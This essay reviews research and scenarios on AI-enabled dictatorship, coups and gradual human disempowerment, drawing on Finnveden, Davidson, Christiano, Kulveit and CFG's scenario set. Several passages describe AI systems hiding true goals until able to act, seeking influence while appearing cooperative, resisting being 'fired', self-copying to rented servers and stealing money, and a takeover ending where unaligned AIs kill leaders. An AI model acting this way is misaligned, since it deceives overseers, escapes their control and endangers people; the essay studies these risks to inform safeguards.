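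A permanent dictatorship sustained by AI requires a solution to alignment, which does not yet exist. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could manage with an easier version than developers usually need, because human-level systems would be enough. The regime could accept slow and expensive safety methods, since it could ban faster competitors, and it might tolerate AI values that were only roughly right if the alternative was a long line of human heirs.

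Even a well-aligned system might drift, because it has to keep learning about the world and what it learns could change its goals, as often happens with people. The proposed remedies are to reset systems regularly to a tested version, to have other systems supervise them, and to put important decisions to a vote among many copies. Voting works well against random errors but doesn't correct a flaw that all the copies share. Testing might find such a flaw, but only if the testers think of the situation that would reveal it. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this premise than of the other two and admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

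Holden Karnofsky had already called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument for the importance of this century, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed, but it is still an argument about machines that nobody has built. No institution has yet relied on AI in this way for ten years, so confidence in predictions about a million years should be low.

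However, a regime would not need to get everything right at the start. It might first invest enough to be safe for a few decades, then use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries, and continue from there. This is a good answer to the objection that no ruler could design a perfect system. It also means that the early decades might be the best opportunity to overthrow such a regime.

Ageing is the one historical limit on dictatorship that AI might remove without changing how officials behave. AI could speed up medicine enough to keep a ruler alive indefinitely, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition. But Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimated that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Both claims can be true, since most dictators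 were less secure than Stalin. Loyal machines would probably do much more than a longer life to keep an ordinary dictator in power.

A ruler who expected to live for a very long time might prefer to make only his own position permanent and leave himself free to change everything else, including his goals. His subjects could then at least hope that he would mellow, although Stalin mellowed little in three decades of rule.

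### A regime with no one left to challenge it

Once an institution is dominant, natural disasters are a small threat to it. Global disasters from asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are rare, and do most of their harm by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems that ran on nuclear power could keep working through such a disaster. Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be just as powerful as the institution, but do not expect humanity to meet any for billions of years.

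AI would make human opponents easier to watch than ever before. In 2022, renting roughly the computing power of one human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, using it to watch one person around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 a year, and watching everyone on Earth would have cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slow rate, watching one person would cost about $400 a year after three decades, and at the fast rate about $300 a year after one. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the regime might only have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

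Caplan was writing about governments of humans when he argued that surveillance does not prolong totalitarian rule. In those governments, the most dangerous doubters were senior officials. If loyal machines replaced those officials, the remaining threats would come from the public, and cameras are good at detecting those. Surveillance and loyal machines would therefore be much more dangerous together than either would be alone.

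The dominance premise assumes that an institution is already dominant. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that the world's major powers could set up such an institution if they agreed to. Even then, they are unsure about cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a more divided world would survive.

### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictatorship could also begin in one country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI might let a small group take power, even in an established democracy. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt this.

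Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, and AI that replaced these people would bring about the loss of refusal described in AI-Dystopia. Davidson and colleagues divide the danger into three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems that replace human staff may obey one leader instead of the law or the institution they work for.
- **Secret loyalty:** an AI system may appear to serve the public while it works for someone else. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.
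- **Exclusive access:** a few executives or officials may keep the most capable systems to themselves, which gives them advantages that nobody else can match or check.

Exclusive access makes the other two risk factors worse, since outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to find a hidden loyalty. The first risk factor, a loyal AI workforce, also matters after a coup. A new ruler usually depends on supporters who can turn against him, but he could replace them with machines. A coup in one country is very different from a permanent world dictatorship, but the same workforce could help a leader both take power and keep it.

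Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Several independent groups should test whether the models follow those rules. Developers should also check models for secret loyalties, protect them from tampering by senior executives, and share capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should require these measures and employ enough technical experts in the executive and the legislature to oversee them. Governments should also buy military AI from more than one supplier, ensure that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup alone, and avoid merging all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

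A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept this but reply that no single person can remove some of them, such as proper government oversight, and that others would be hard to abolish if people understood why they exist. Safeguards might also stop a leader from considering a coup, since people may only be tempted when they see a clear opportunity. That seems plausible for an opportunist, but much less so for someone who has planned to take over for years.

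Barak's 2026 essay conflicts with one part of this plan, since he thinks it would be hopeless to rely on AI systems refusing to join a power grab. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Davidson and colleagues treat refusal as one protection among many and mostly want AI systems to follow the law. This gives a company less discretion than deciding for itself when its AI systems should defy a government. But laws are often disputed. If a president claimed emergency powers and a court objected, someone would still have to decide which of them the AI systems should obey.

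In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter raised a different problem with the enforcement premise. A person who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily also use humans to control it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, he would have made it very easy for it to take power. Finnveden and colleagues agree that if alignment fails, misaligned AI is more likely than humans to rule. This risk gives a would-be dictator a good reason to hesitate, but if he goes ahead, everyone else could end up ruled by misaligned AI. Progress on alignment would also remove his reason to hesitate.

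### Totalitarianism, war, decay and quieter losses

Martin (2024) is less worried about totalitarianism than Davidson and colleagues are about coups. He wrote *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. The report sorts disasters that follow from human decisions about AI, excluding AI takeovers, into four categories.

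| Category | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI causes or worsens a war that leads to global catastrophe or extinction | Moderate | High |
| Expansionist totalitarianism | One group imposes its values on the rest of humanity, with no possibility of resistance or change | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Society breaks down or becomes dangerously fragile without one decisive war or takeover | High | Low to moderate |
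| Non-anthropocentric disasters | There is no obvious dystopia, but the future is much worse than it could be | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Martin separates the categories with a decision tree. If humans go extinct in a war driven by AI, the outcome is war. If they go extinct because people use AI-made weapons, or because AI has made civilisation too fragile, the outcome is decay. If humans survive under a permanent social order that curtails their potential, the outcome is totalitarianism if that order looks horrible and a non-anthropocentric disaster if it doesn't.

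The last distinction separates futures that Ord would group together. Ord's enforced dystopia usually looks horrible and would count as totalitarianism. A desired dystopia might look delightful, so Martin would put it in the same category as continued animal suffering or an acceptable set of values that nobody can ever improve. Martin's division is closer to ordinary usage, but under it a regime could stop counting as totalitarian by making its subjects happier.

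The stories do not always fit the tree. In "Hell on Earth", cruel ideologies spread so effectively that they permanently corrupt human values and prolong suffering indefinitely. Martin lists this under decay, although people survive and the result is horrible. In "Let them Eat Cake", automation leaves most people without work or influence, and some governments commit atrocities. He lists this under totalitarianism, although the summary does not describe a permanent order. Decay seems to be as much a pathway as an outcome, and a society that goes through it could end in extinction, tyranny or recovery.

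Two of his other stories begin with an attempt to prevent disaster. In "Freedom in Security", a Western alliance introduces temporary surveillance to guard against terrorists and rogue AI, and never removes it. In "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", a company with an aligned superintelligence fears what its rivals might build and creates a world government to stop them. These rulers may believe they are protecting humanity, like the surveillance state in Tegmark's 1984 scenario.

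Martin rates totalitarianism as implausible for two reasons. Totalitarian states are historically rare, and most stories in which one conquers the world assume that advanced AI would give such states an extreme advantage, for which he has found no good evidence. He thinks a mild increase in authoritarianism is more likely. Totalitarian states were rare when rulers needed millions of people to cooperate, so their rarity may not be good evidence about a world where rulers can use machines instead. His second reason is stronger, because Davidson and colleagues mainly explain how someone might take over one country, and that ruler would still have to deal with all the others.

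Martin says the ratings are based on first impressions. He also draws on a 2019 survey of AI researchers, who put about 40% of the probability on war, misuse or other outcomes outside the main AI takeover scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was only two out of seven.

### Rival states

The best objection to the dominance premise is that rival states exist. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subdue the rest of the world. Caplan answered that modern communications made it highly implausible for anyone to keep a monopoly long enough to do so.

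Davidson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve much faster than its competitors, so its lead might grow instead of shrinking. Suppose a rival always learns the leader's secrets after six months. The rival stays nearly level if progress is slow, but six months could be decisive if the leader's AI has designed several new generations of itself in the meantime. Caplan's objection therefore depends on the speed of progress at least as much as on the spread of information.

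In Caplan's account, rival countries also protect freedom in two ways. Their wealth demoralises a dictatorship's officials, and their armies threaten it if it falls behind. AI officials might not be demoralised. The military threat would remain, but a closed country with millions of AI researchers might no longer need foreign ideas to keep up.

Rivalry between countries protects against permanent dictatorship, but mainly as long as at least one strong country stays free. It could also make a coup at home easier, because fear of a rival could push an army to adopt autonomous weapons before it has proper safeguards. The rivals could also all become dictatorships, and they might make peace without any of them becoming free. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival powers could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, so that neither side would have to trust the other to keep its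 word. If the parties were dictators, that compromise could preserve all of their regimes.

### Fragile regimes

Dictators also make terrible mistakes because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler made his own defeat certain by declaring war on the United States. Caplan sees this as a general weakness, since warning of disaster can sound like disloyalty. This weakness counts against the enforcement premise, because an institution can pursue its goals faithfully and still destroy itself through ignorance.

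An AI adviser has no family to protect and need not fear prison, so it could be more honest than a general. But a ruler who punishes bad news might also prefer machines that do not deliver any, and developers could train them to please him. He could then end up with a more sophisticated version of the flattery he already gets, though a wiser dictator would gain a lot from AI.

A fragile dictatorship could still end badly. If a government controlled the whole world, one of its mistakes could affect everybody, with no other country to help the survivors. Bostrom's point about plateaus applies to such a regime, which can be unrecoverable because it is more likely to be followed by collapse or extinction than by freedom.

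### AI for citizens and oversight bodies

New technology has sometimes weakened dictators. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance, and some of Orwell's critics took this as proof that he was wrong about technology. Caplan replied that future technology might have different effects. He advised leaving individuals free to use new technologies and heavily scrutinising governments' use of them.

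Barak similarly proposes giving citizens and oversight bodies strong AI. Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to have access to advanced AI, though they would add many more controls inside the companies that build it. If this worked, no leader could gain the overwhelming advantage that the dominance premise assumes. It would also reduce the danger from a small trusted group, such as the committee in *AI 2027*'s more hopeful ending.

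Wider access to AI would do little against an already dominant regime, which could confiscate the systems or run far more of its own. Davidson and colleagues therefore want their safeguards in place before AI can seriously help a coup. They think even powerful leaders have good reason to agree to these safeguards now, while none of them knows who will have the best systems later. That reason will weaken for any leader who begins to pull ahead.

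## Gradual disempowerment: a bad future that nobody chose

Safeguards against coups offer little protection when nobody is trying to take control. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and ordinary people replace human workers and advisers with AI because the AI is cheaper or better. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it. Together, they could leave humans with no real influence over the economy, culture or the state, without a dictator seizing power or an AI system rebelling. There might not even be a crisis like the one that ends Barak's hot mess. If everyone disliked the result but nobody could stop without putting themselves at a serious disadvantage, it would be what Ord calls an undesired dystopia.

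### Getting what you measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of how this could happen. He argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not start with a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. The first half of his essay depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. To get Bob to vote for Alice, a campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good.

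Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen this gap. People would have AI pursue stand-ins for what they want, and for a while the stand-ins would work. For example, a police force might ask for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security, and AI could deliver some of that by preventing crime. More capable AI might reduce complaints more easily by hiding police failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors who wanted to do good with their profits might end up with advisers who only made them think they were succeeding.

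At first, people would notice such problems and fix them. They might add an independent survey to the police statistics, or ban a manipulative sales technique. But the system would eventually become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Christiano thought that millions of systems with simple goals would end up opposing large attempts at reform.

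Christiano doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. Many would sense a problem and support reforms, but most of these would be badly aimed, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the goals of AI systems were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". It resembles a whimper in Bostrom's sense, because in this scenario civilisation eventually spreads through the stars, but today's human values are only one rather weak influence on it among many.

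The second half of *What failure looks like* describes a "bang". Some AI systems learn to seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock sets off a series of failures from which humans cannot recover, and the systems stop cooperating. Christiano thought the slow decline he called a "whimper" could end abruptly in this way.

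In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people could not simply reverse the process. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom humanity has delegated its work. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the employees are together powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to fire them.

### Why institutions have served people

Christiano was describing what might happen if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control even if developers succeed. A peer-reviewed version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a major machine learning conference later that year as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report experiments. The argument has six steps:

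1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence become weaker.
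4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, cultures and states affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, humans could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

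The argument depends mostly on the second step. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to pay them enough to turn up, and he benefits if the town has a school and a clinic. His need for their labour protects them whether or not they vote. People easily overlook this protection because every society so far has had it.

### The economy, culture and the state

Most people get their income by working, and companies compete for that money by making things people want. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, income would go mainly to whoever owned the AI systems and the land and energy those systems used. Companies might then earn more from trading with other automated companies than from selling to households.

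People would also hand over decisions to AI. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a hypothetical chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions. She has to use it too, and its advice is so consistently good that her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". A general whose enemy uses AI is under the same pressure, and neither has to believe that AI should be in charge.

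Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. People write the songs, spread the rumours and choose which customs to pass on, so an idea that ruined everyone who adopted it would soon run out of adopters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical essay from August 2025, calls it a great point that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Suppose a movement persuades most of a country's young people to live alone with AI companions and have no children. In the past, such a country would have run short of workers and soldiers, and its neighbours would have had good reason not to copy it. If machines did the work, the country might look like a success for decades.

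States have relied on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. This explanation probably leaves out too much. People also won rights by arguing that they deserved them, and the Soviet Union educated its citizens well without setting them free. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that governments treat their people better when they rely on them.

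### A state that no longer lives on wages

Taxes show how this dependence could end. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, with $60 billion from taxes on wages, $25 billion from taxes on purchases and $15 billion from taxes on company profits. If it lets schools and hospitals decay, wages eventually fall, and its tax revenue falls too. A general strike would endanger more than half of its budget, so even a selfish government would hesitate to provoke one.

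Over the next twenty years, AI takes over most jobs. Taxes on wages bring in only $5 billion, but AI companies are so profitable that taxes on profits bring in $250 billion. Taxes on purchases still raise $25 billion, although most people now live on public payments, so the government is largely taxing money it paid out. Its total income is $280 billion, and it can afford to treat its citizens much better than before.

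A general strike would now endanger less than 2% of the government's income. AI companies provide nearly 90% of it, so the government has to take them seriously if they threaten to move abroad. Spending on schools no longer brings a financial return. Citizens can still vote, but a government that ignored the result would have much less to fear from people who refused to work, pay taxes or fight, especially if AI also staffed the police and the army.

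Kulveit and colleagues compare this with a rentier state, which lives on income from something like oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Rulers of such states can often ignore the public, though the comparison does not show that they always will. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is, which suggests that good institutions can survive sudden oil wealth. However, most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay tax on their wages, so Norway never faced the change in the example. Its experience suggests that strong institutions help, but it is weaker evidence that they would be enough.

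### How the losses reinforce one another

A natural reply is that people would notice and use whatever influence they had left. Voters could tax AI heavily or reserve some jobs for humans, and consumers could boycott companies with no human staff.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that each remedy depends on another system that is also changing. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, laws and attitudes become more favourable to AI, which makes the companies richer and lets them lobby more. People who get their news from AI systems, and perhaps have AI friends, may find it harder to organise against the change. A government that protected human jobs anyway might fall behind its neighbours economically, and its own officials would then press it to stop.

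Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone lying or breaking the law, and it might continue even if people saw the danger. The leaders of AI companies already warn about the risks of their products but keep building them, often arguing that a competitor would do so otherwise.

### What separates this from a sudden takeover

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven stories in which AI systems gain control. It finds that three variables are enough to tell them apart: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what is wrong with the systems' goals. Developers may train a system towards a goal that people don't really want (outer misalignment), or training may give the system a different goal from the one its developers chose (inner misalignment).

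| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Who takes over? | What is wrong with the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One system | Outer or inner misalignment |
| Flash economy | Yes, within months | Several systems | Outer: they maximise production |
| Christiano's whimper | No | Many systems | Outer: they pursue easy measures of what people want |
| A later story by Christiano | No | Many systems | Outer: they make the world look good to human judges |
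| Production web | No | Many systems | Outer: they maximise production |
| Christiano's bang | No | Many systems | Inner: they have unrelated goals and seek influence |
| One system pulls ahead | No | One system out of many | Outer or inner misalignment |

In the classic sudden takeover scenario, called "brain in a box", a single AI becomes superintelligent while the world still looks much like today's, and control passes to it at a fairly definite time. Clarke and Martin find no such point in the "whimper" scenario, where AI systems' goals slowly gain influence at the expense of human ones.

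Clarke and Martin also explain why some slow scenarios end better than others. People judge AI systems through a limited set of measurements, such as output, approval ratings and reported crime. If the measurements are detailed, the systems can't easily do people serious harm without it showing, so life keeps looking good for longer. Clarke and Martin guess that there is maybe a 50:50 chance that the systems in Christiano's whimper scenario would leave some humans alone. They expect human extinction if the systems only maximise production, because people use resources that the machines could use for something else.

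But better measurement also prevents many of the small accidents that would have warned people, so the public may see less reason to intervene. Clarke and Martin think something else, probably strong competition, is then needed to explain why people keep deploying these systems after critics have pointed out the danger.

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as slow and involving many systems, which puts it closest to the whimper. It doesn't fit the last variable well, because each AI system might do exactly what its owner wants. The fault would then be in the economy or the state that rewards owners for replacing people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a broader set of categories and classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many actors and no single defining event.

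*How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?*, a follow-up to Clarke and Martin's post, compares the same stories by the assumptions each requires about human decisions, competitive pressure, the power of the AI systems and how well small fixes work. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any one system to be very powerful, since none has to defeat humanity. It does require strong competitive pressure, because many companies would probably keep people in charge if doing so cost them only a little.

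### Dystopia, takeover or extinction?

Gradual disempowerment could lead to several outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may become much richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they have about as much say over their lives as farm animals and may struggle to meet basic needs.

A comfortable population without any influence would live in a dystopia by Sparrow's standard, because it would depend entirely on systems it could not check. Many of the people living there might disagree. If AI systems made all the important decisions, this would also be an AI takeover, even though people had handed over each decision themselves. If a few human owners still controlled the systems, it would be power concentration, though even the owners might not know whether they were still in control.

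Kulveit and colleagues call the permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe in its own right. They say it could plausibly lead to "human extinction or similar outcomes", because the loss would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish.

The step to extinction is the least secure part of the argument. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and the human share of it falls to 1%. People would have ten times as much income as before. They could afford plenty of anything that machines produce cheaply, such as electronics, but there would be no more land than there is now. If automated companies competed for the land, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional extinction, food could become expensive. People with 1% of the money might be able to buy only about 1% of the land, though that would still keep a lot of people alive.

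Humans would die out only if they lost that last share as well. This could happen if the share kept shrinking, or if the state stopped enforcing the property rights of people it no longer needed. Either would require more than the slow loss of influence in the earlier steps.

### Would people put up with it?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that the decline would be smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He argues that feedback in both accounts only makes things worse. People in them also hardly fight back, which he thinks is unlikely given history.

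He describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation:** people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause an upheaval before any such thing happens.
- **Mobilisation:** people who lose jobs or status may organise against AI, while those who earn their living from it organise in its defence.
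- **Path dependence:** early choices can be hard to undo. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the decision shaped railways long afterwards. Early rules about AI could have similarly lasting effects.
- **Divergence:** the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.
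- **Attachment and reactance:** some people will bond with AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and push back to regain it.

Jedlička therefore expects societies to diverge, with some restricting AI, some fighting over it and some perhaps drifting into disempowerment. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could frighten people into preventing it.

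His main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also mentions the printing press, which helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and contributed to the religious conflicts that followed, though it did not cause the Reformation by itself. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI.

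These cases show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. British workers did better later in the century, when they formed unions and won the vote. Much of their strength came from being needed to run the factories, and the Hollywood writers had the same advantage. AI would remove that advantage, so resistance is likely to be much more effective while employers and governments still need people.

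Some of the mechanisms could also speed up disempowerment. People who love their AI companions may vote to protect them, and path dependence can preserve a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. Differences between countries seem to be the best reason for hope, because a country that kept people in charge could be an example to others. But it would have to stay strong enough to avoid being pushed aside, and Christiano expected such countries to fall behind quickly.

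Jedlička allows that events could follow the scenarios of gradual disempowerment for a long time before unrest erupts without warning, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He offers no way to estimate how likely each outcome is. His criticism gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a turbulent decline could also end in disempowerment.

### Aligned AI, shared ownership and the chance to correct course

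Another objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could handle many problems better. Refusing to hand over control might then be a grave mistake. The argument is convincing for particular decisions. A hospital that lets AI read its scans may save lives, and it can return to human radiologists as long as some remain. The danger that Christiano and Kulveit describe comes later, when people can no longer regain control over the decisions they have handed to AI.

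The same essay suggests that people could respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they appear, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover may be obvious only when it is too late. The gradual pace does help, but societies already depended on fossil fuels by the time the damage to the climate was clear, and they have been slow to change course even though hardly anybody wanted the damage.

Aligned AI might also warn people. In a LessWrong discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant argued that current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, since nobody knows what to do even if they succeed. Another disagreed and brought up corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. An honest AI adviser could tell its user that her country was losing control of its future, but she could do little alone if the remedy it proposed was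 to reform the entire government. Duvenaud similarly argues that competition would drive a race to the bottom even if everybody had a perfectly aligned personal AI.

Two economic remedies would make poverty much less likely, but they could still leave people with little power. If every citizen owned shares in the whole economy through an index fund, people would gain from automation even without jobs. However, the fastest-growing companies might be private and therefore outside the fund, and shareholders who cannot understand what their companies do have little control over them. The state could also tax AI companies to pay everyone an income, but people with no other income would have to defend it in every budget, and they would have no labour to withhold if they lost.

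Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence humans still have in each area, to detect a decline early. One simple indicator would be the share of public revenue that comes from wages. They also suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing the income that AI generates, and making democratic institutions faster and more representative. But they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Voters would have the best chance of getting such measures passed while a strike could still cost their government most of its income.

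## Five scenarios written for European policymakers

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), a scenario set from the think tank CFG, is meant to help officials choose policies early, before they know which future they are preparing for. It tells five stories about the coming years, each with two endings. One of the ten endings describes a permanent dystopia and a few others contain parts of one, though none is labelled "dystopia".

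### From 25 factors to ten endings

CFG worked on the set from August 2024 to April 2025. The team first listed 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI. It then dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of others. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. Nine factors remained, which amount to these yes-or-no questions:

- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
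- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI aligned when it is too capable for humans to judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Has anyone published the weights of a very large model? (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.)
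- Have the American and Chinese governments both started huge projects to beat each other?
- Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed on binding limits?

CFG then used morphological analysis, which combines answers to the questions and discards implausible combinations. The Government Office for Science had used the same method for its first AI scenarios. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that clashed, rather than examining each combination. It decided, for example, that governments would not start an arms race unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. This rule excludes one pair of answers, which removes the 2⁷, or 128, combinations that contain it. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

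It discarded some plausible combinations as less useful, including worlds where powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

Twenty experts from outside the team commented on drafts. CFG invited people from universities, civil society and government, but nobody who worked directly for industry. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, and it added a second ending after experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a tense balance. Two of the experts had co-written *AI 2027*, and another, Tom Davidson, had co-written *AI-enabled coups*. Similarities between CFG's stories and those works are therefore weak evidence that either is right.

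### The five worlds

The differences between the scenarios can be summarised on two axes: how fast AI progresses and how centralised its development is. Özcan and colleagues say the axes are not precisely defined and each scenario's position is approximate. The table places each scenario according to what happens in its story.

| Scenario | Speed of progress | Who develops the most advanced AI | Endings |
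|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slowest | Many developers, some of whom publish their models | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | Gradual | Five American companies | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Fast until an accident | A few companies under growing state control | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | Fast | Two state-backed projects | Hot war; Multipolar world |
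| Take-off | Fastest | One leading company in each of the US and China, with others behind | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, and the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. The outcome is better if the run disappoints, because AI becomes cheap and ordinary and most people have time to adapt. If the run succeeds, a competitor publishes a similar model about four months later. Outsiders remove that model's safeguards, and hackers use it to attack companies and local governments.

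In Big AI, assistants become part of daily life, and a handful of companies control them. Europe either builds a competitive alternative, in "The agent economy", or is left without one.

In "Diplomacy", an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft, before the authorities shut it down. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the stories, sets this accident in late 2027. The accident later leads the United States and China to agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models. In the "Licensed utopia" ending, researchers learn to detect deception inside a model, and a treaty lets a few licensed companies continue under inspection. In the "Unstable pause" ending, models become harder to understand, outside researchers can't study the newest ones, and both governments resume using them in classified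 facilities.

In Arms race, China proposes a pause in military AI in 2028, and the United States refuses because neither side could verify it. In one version, China then invades Taiwan, and automated weapons escalate the war to the edge of a nuclear exchange. In the other, China blockades Taiwan, an American president makes concessions to avoid nuclear war, and the world divides into three wary blocs.

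In Take-off, AI takes over AI research. By 2030 it runs entire organisations, and human executives approve what it recommends. Afterwards it either looks after people or turns out to have only pretended to care about them.

### Silicon blackmail

Several of these endings are grim without being dystopias. A war may lead to almost any kind of society, and in "Decentralised mayhem" governments eventually build better defences. "Silicon blackmail" comes closer to dystopia, because a few companies gain power that even governments struggle to challenge.

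In 2027 the American president bars cloud providers from hosting training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for open models. The order is written to apply abroad, and the president threatens tighter chip export controls to enforce it. This removes most alternatives to the five companies. Two of them suspend their European services over regulation, while the other three lobby to weaken the rules and hint that they may leave too. The European Commission refuses to give in. Within weeks, American firms start pausing their operations across the EU, which struggles to keep essential digital services running.

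In "The agent economy", the United States also bans large open models, but Europe responds by requiring all models built with public money to be open. A European company trains a competitive model in a new European data centre. One American company leaves and four stay.

The endings differ in how far the American order reaches and whether Europe has a model of its own by then. European governments can influence only the second, and they have to do so years earlier, when they argue about where to build data centres and who should pay for them.

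The companies have real power, but this scenario is at most a mild dystopia. Europeans can still vote, and their governments can still refuse a demand, though with serious consequences. Nobody has used AI to make opposition impossible.

### Loss of control

In the last ending, set in early 2032, bird-sized drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. Their replacements all want to build robots as quickly as possible. People gradually realize that most advanced AI systems were never aligned, and had waited to act until they controlled enough of the economy, the armed forces and the computer networks. The systems also disagree with one another, so to avoid a war that could destroy them all, they design a single successor, called Descendent, to pursue a weighted compromise between their goals.

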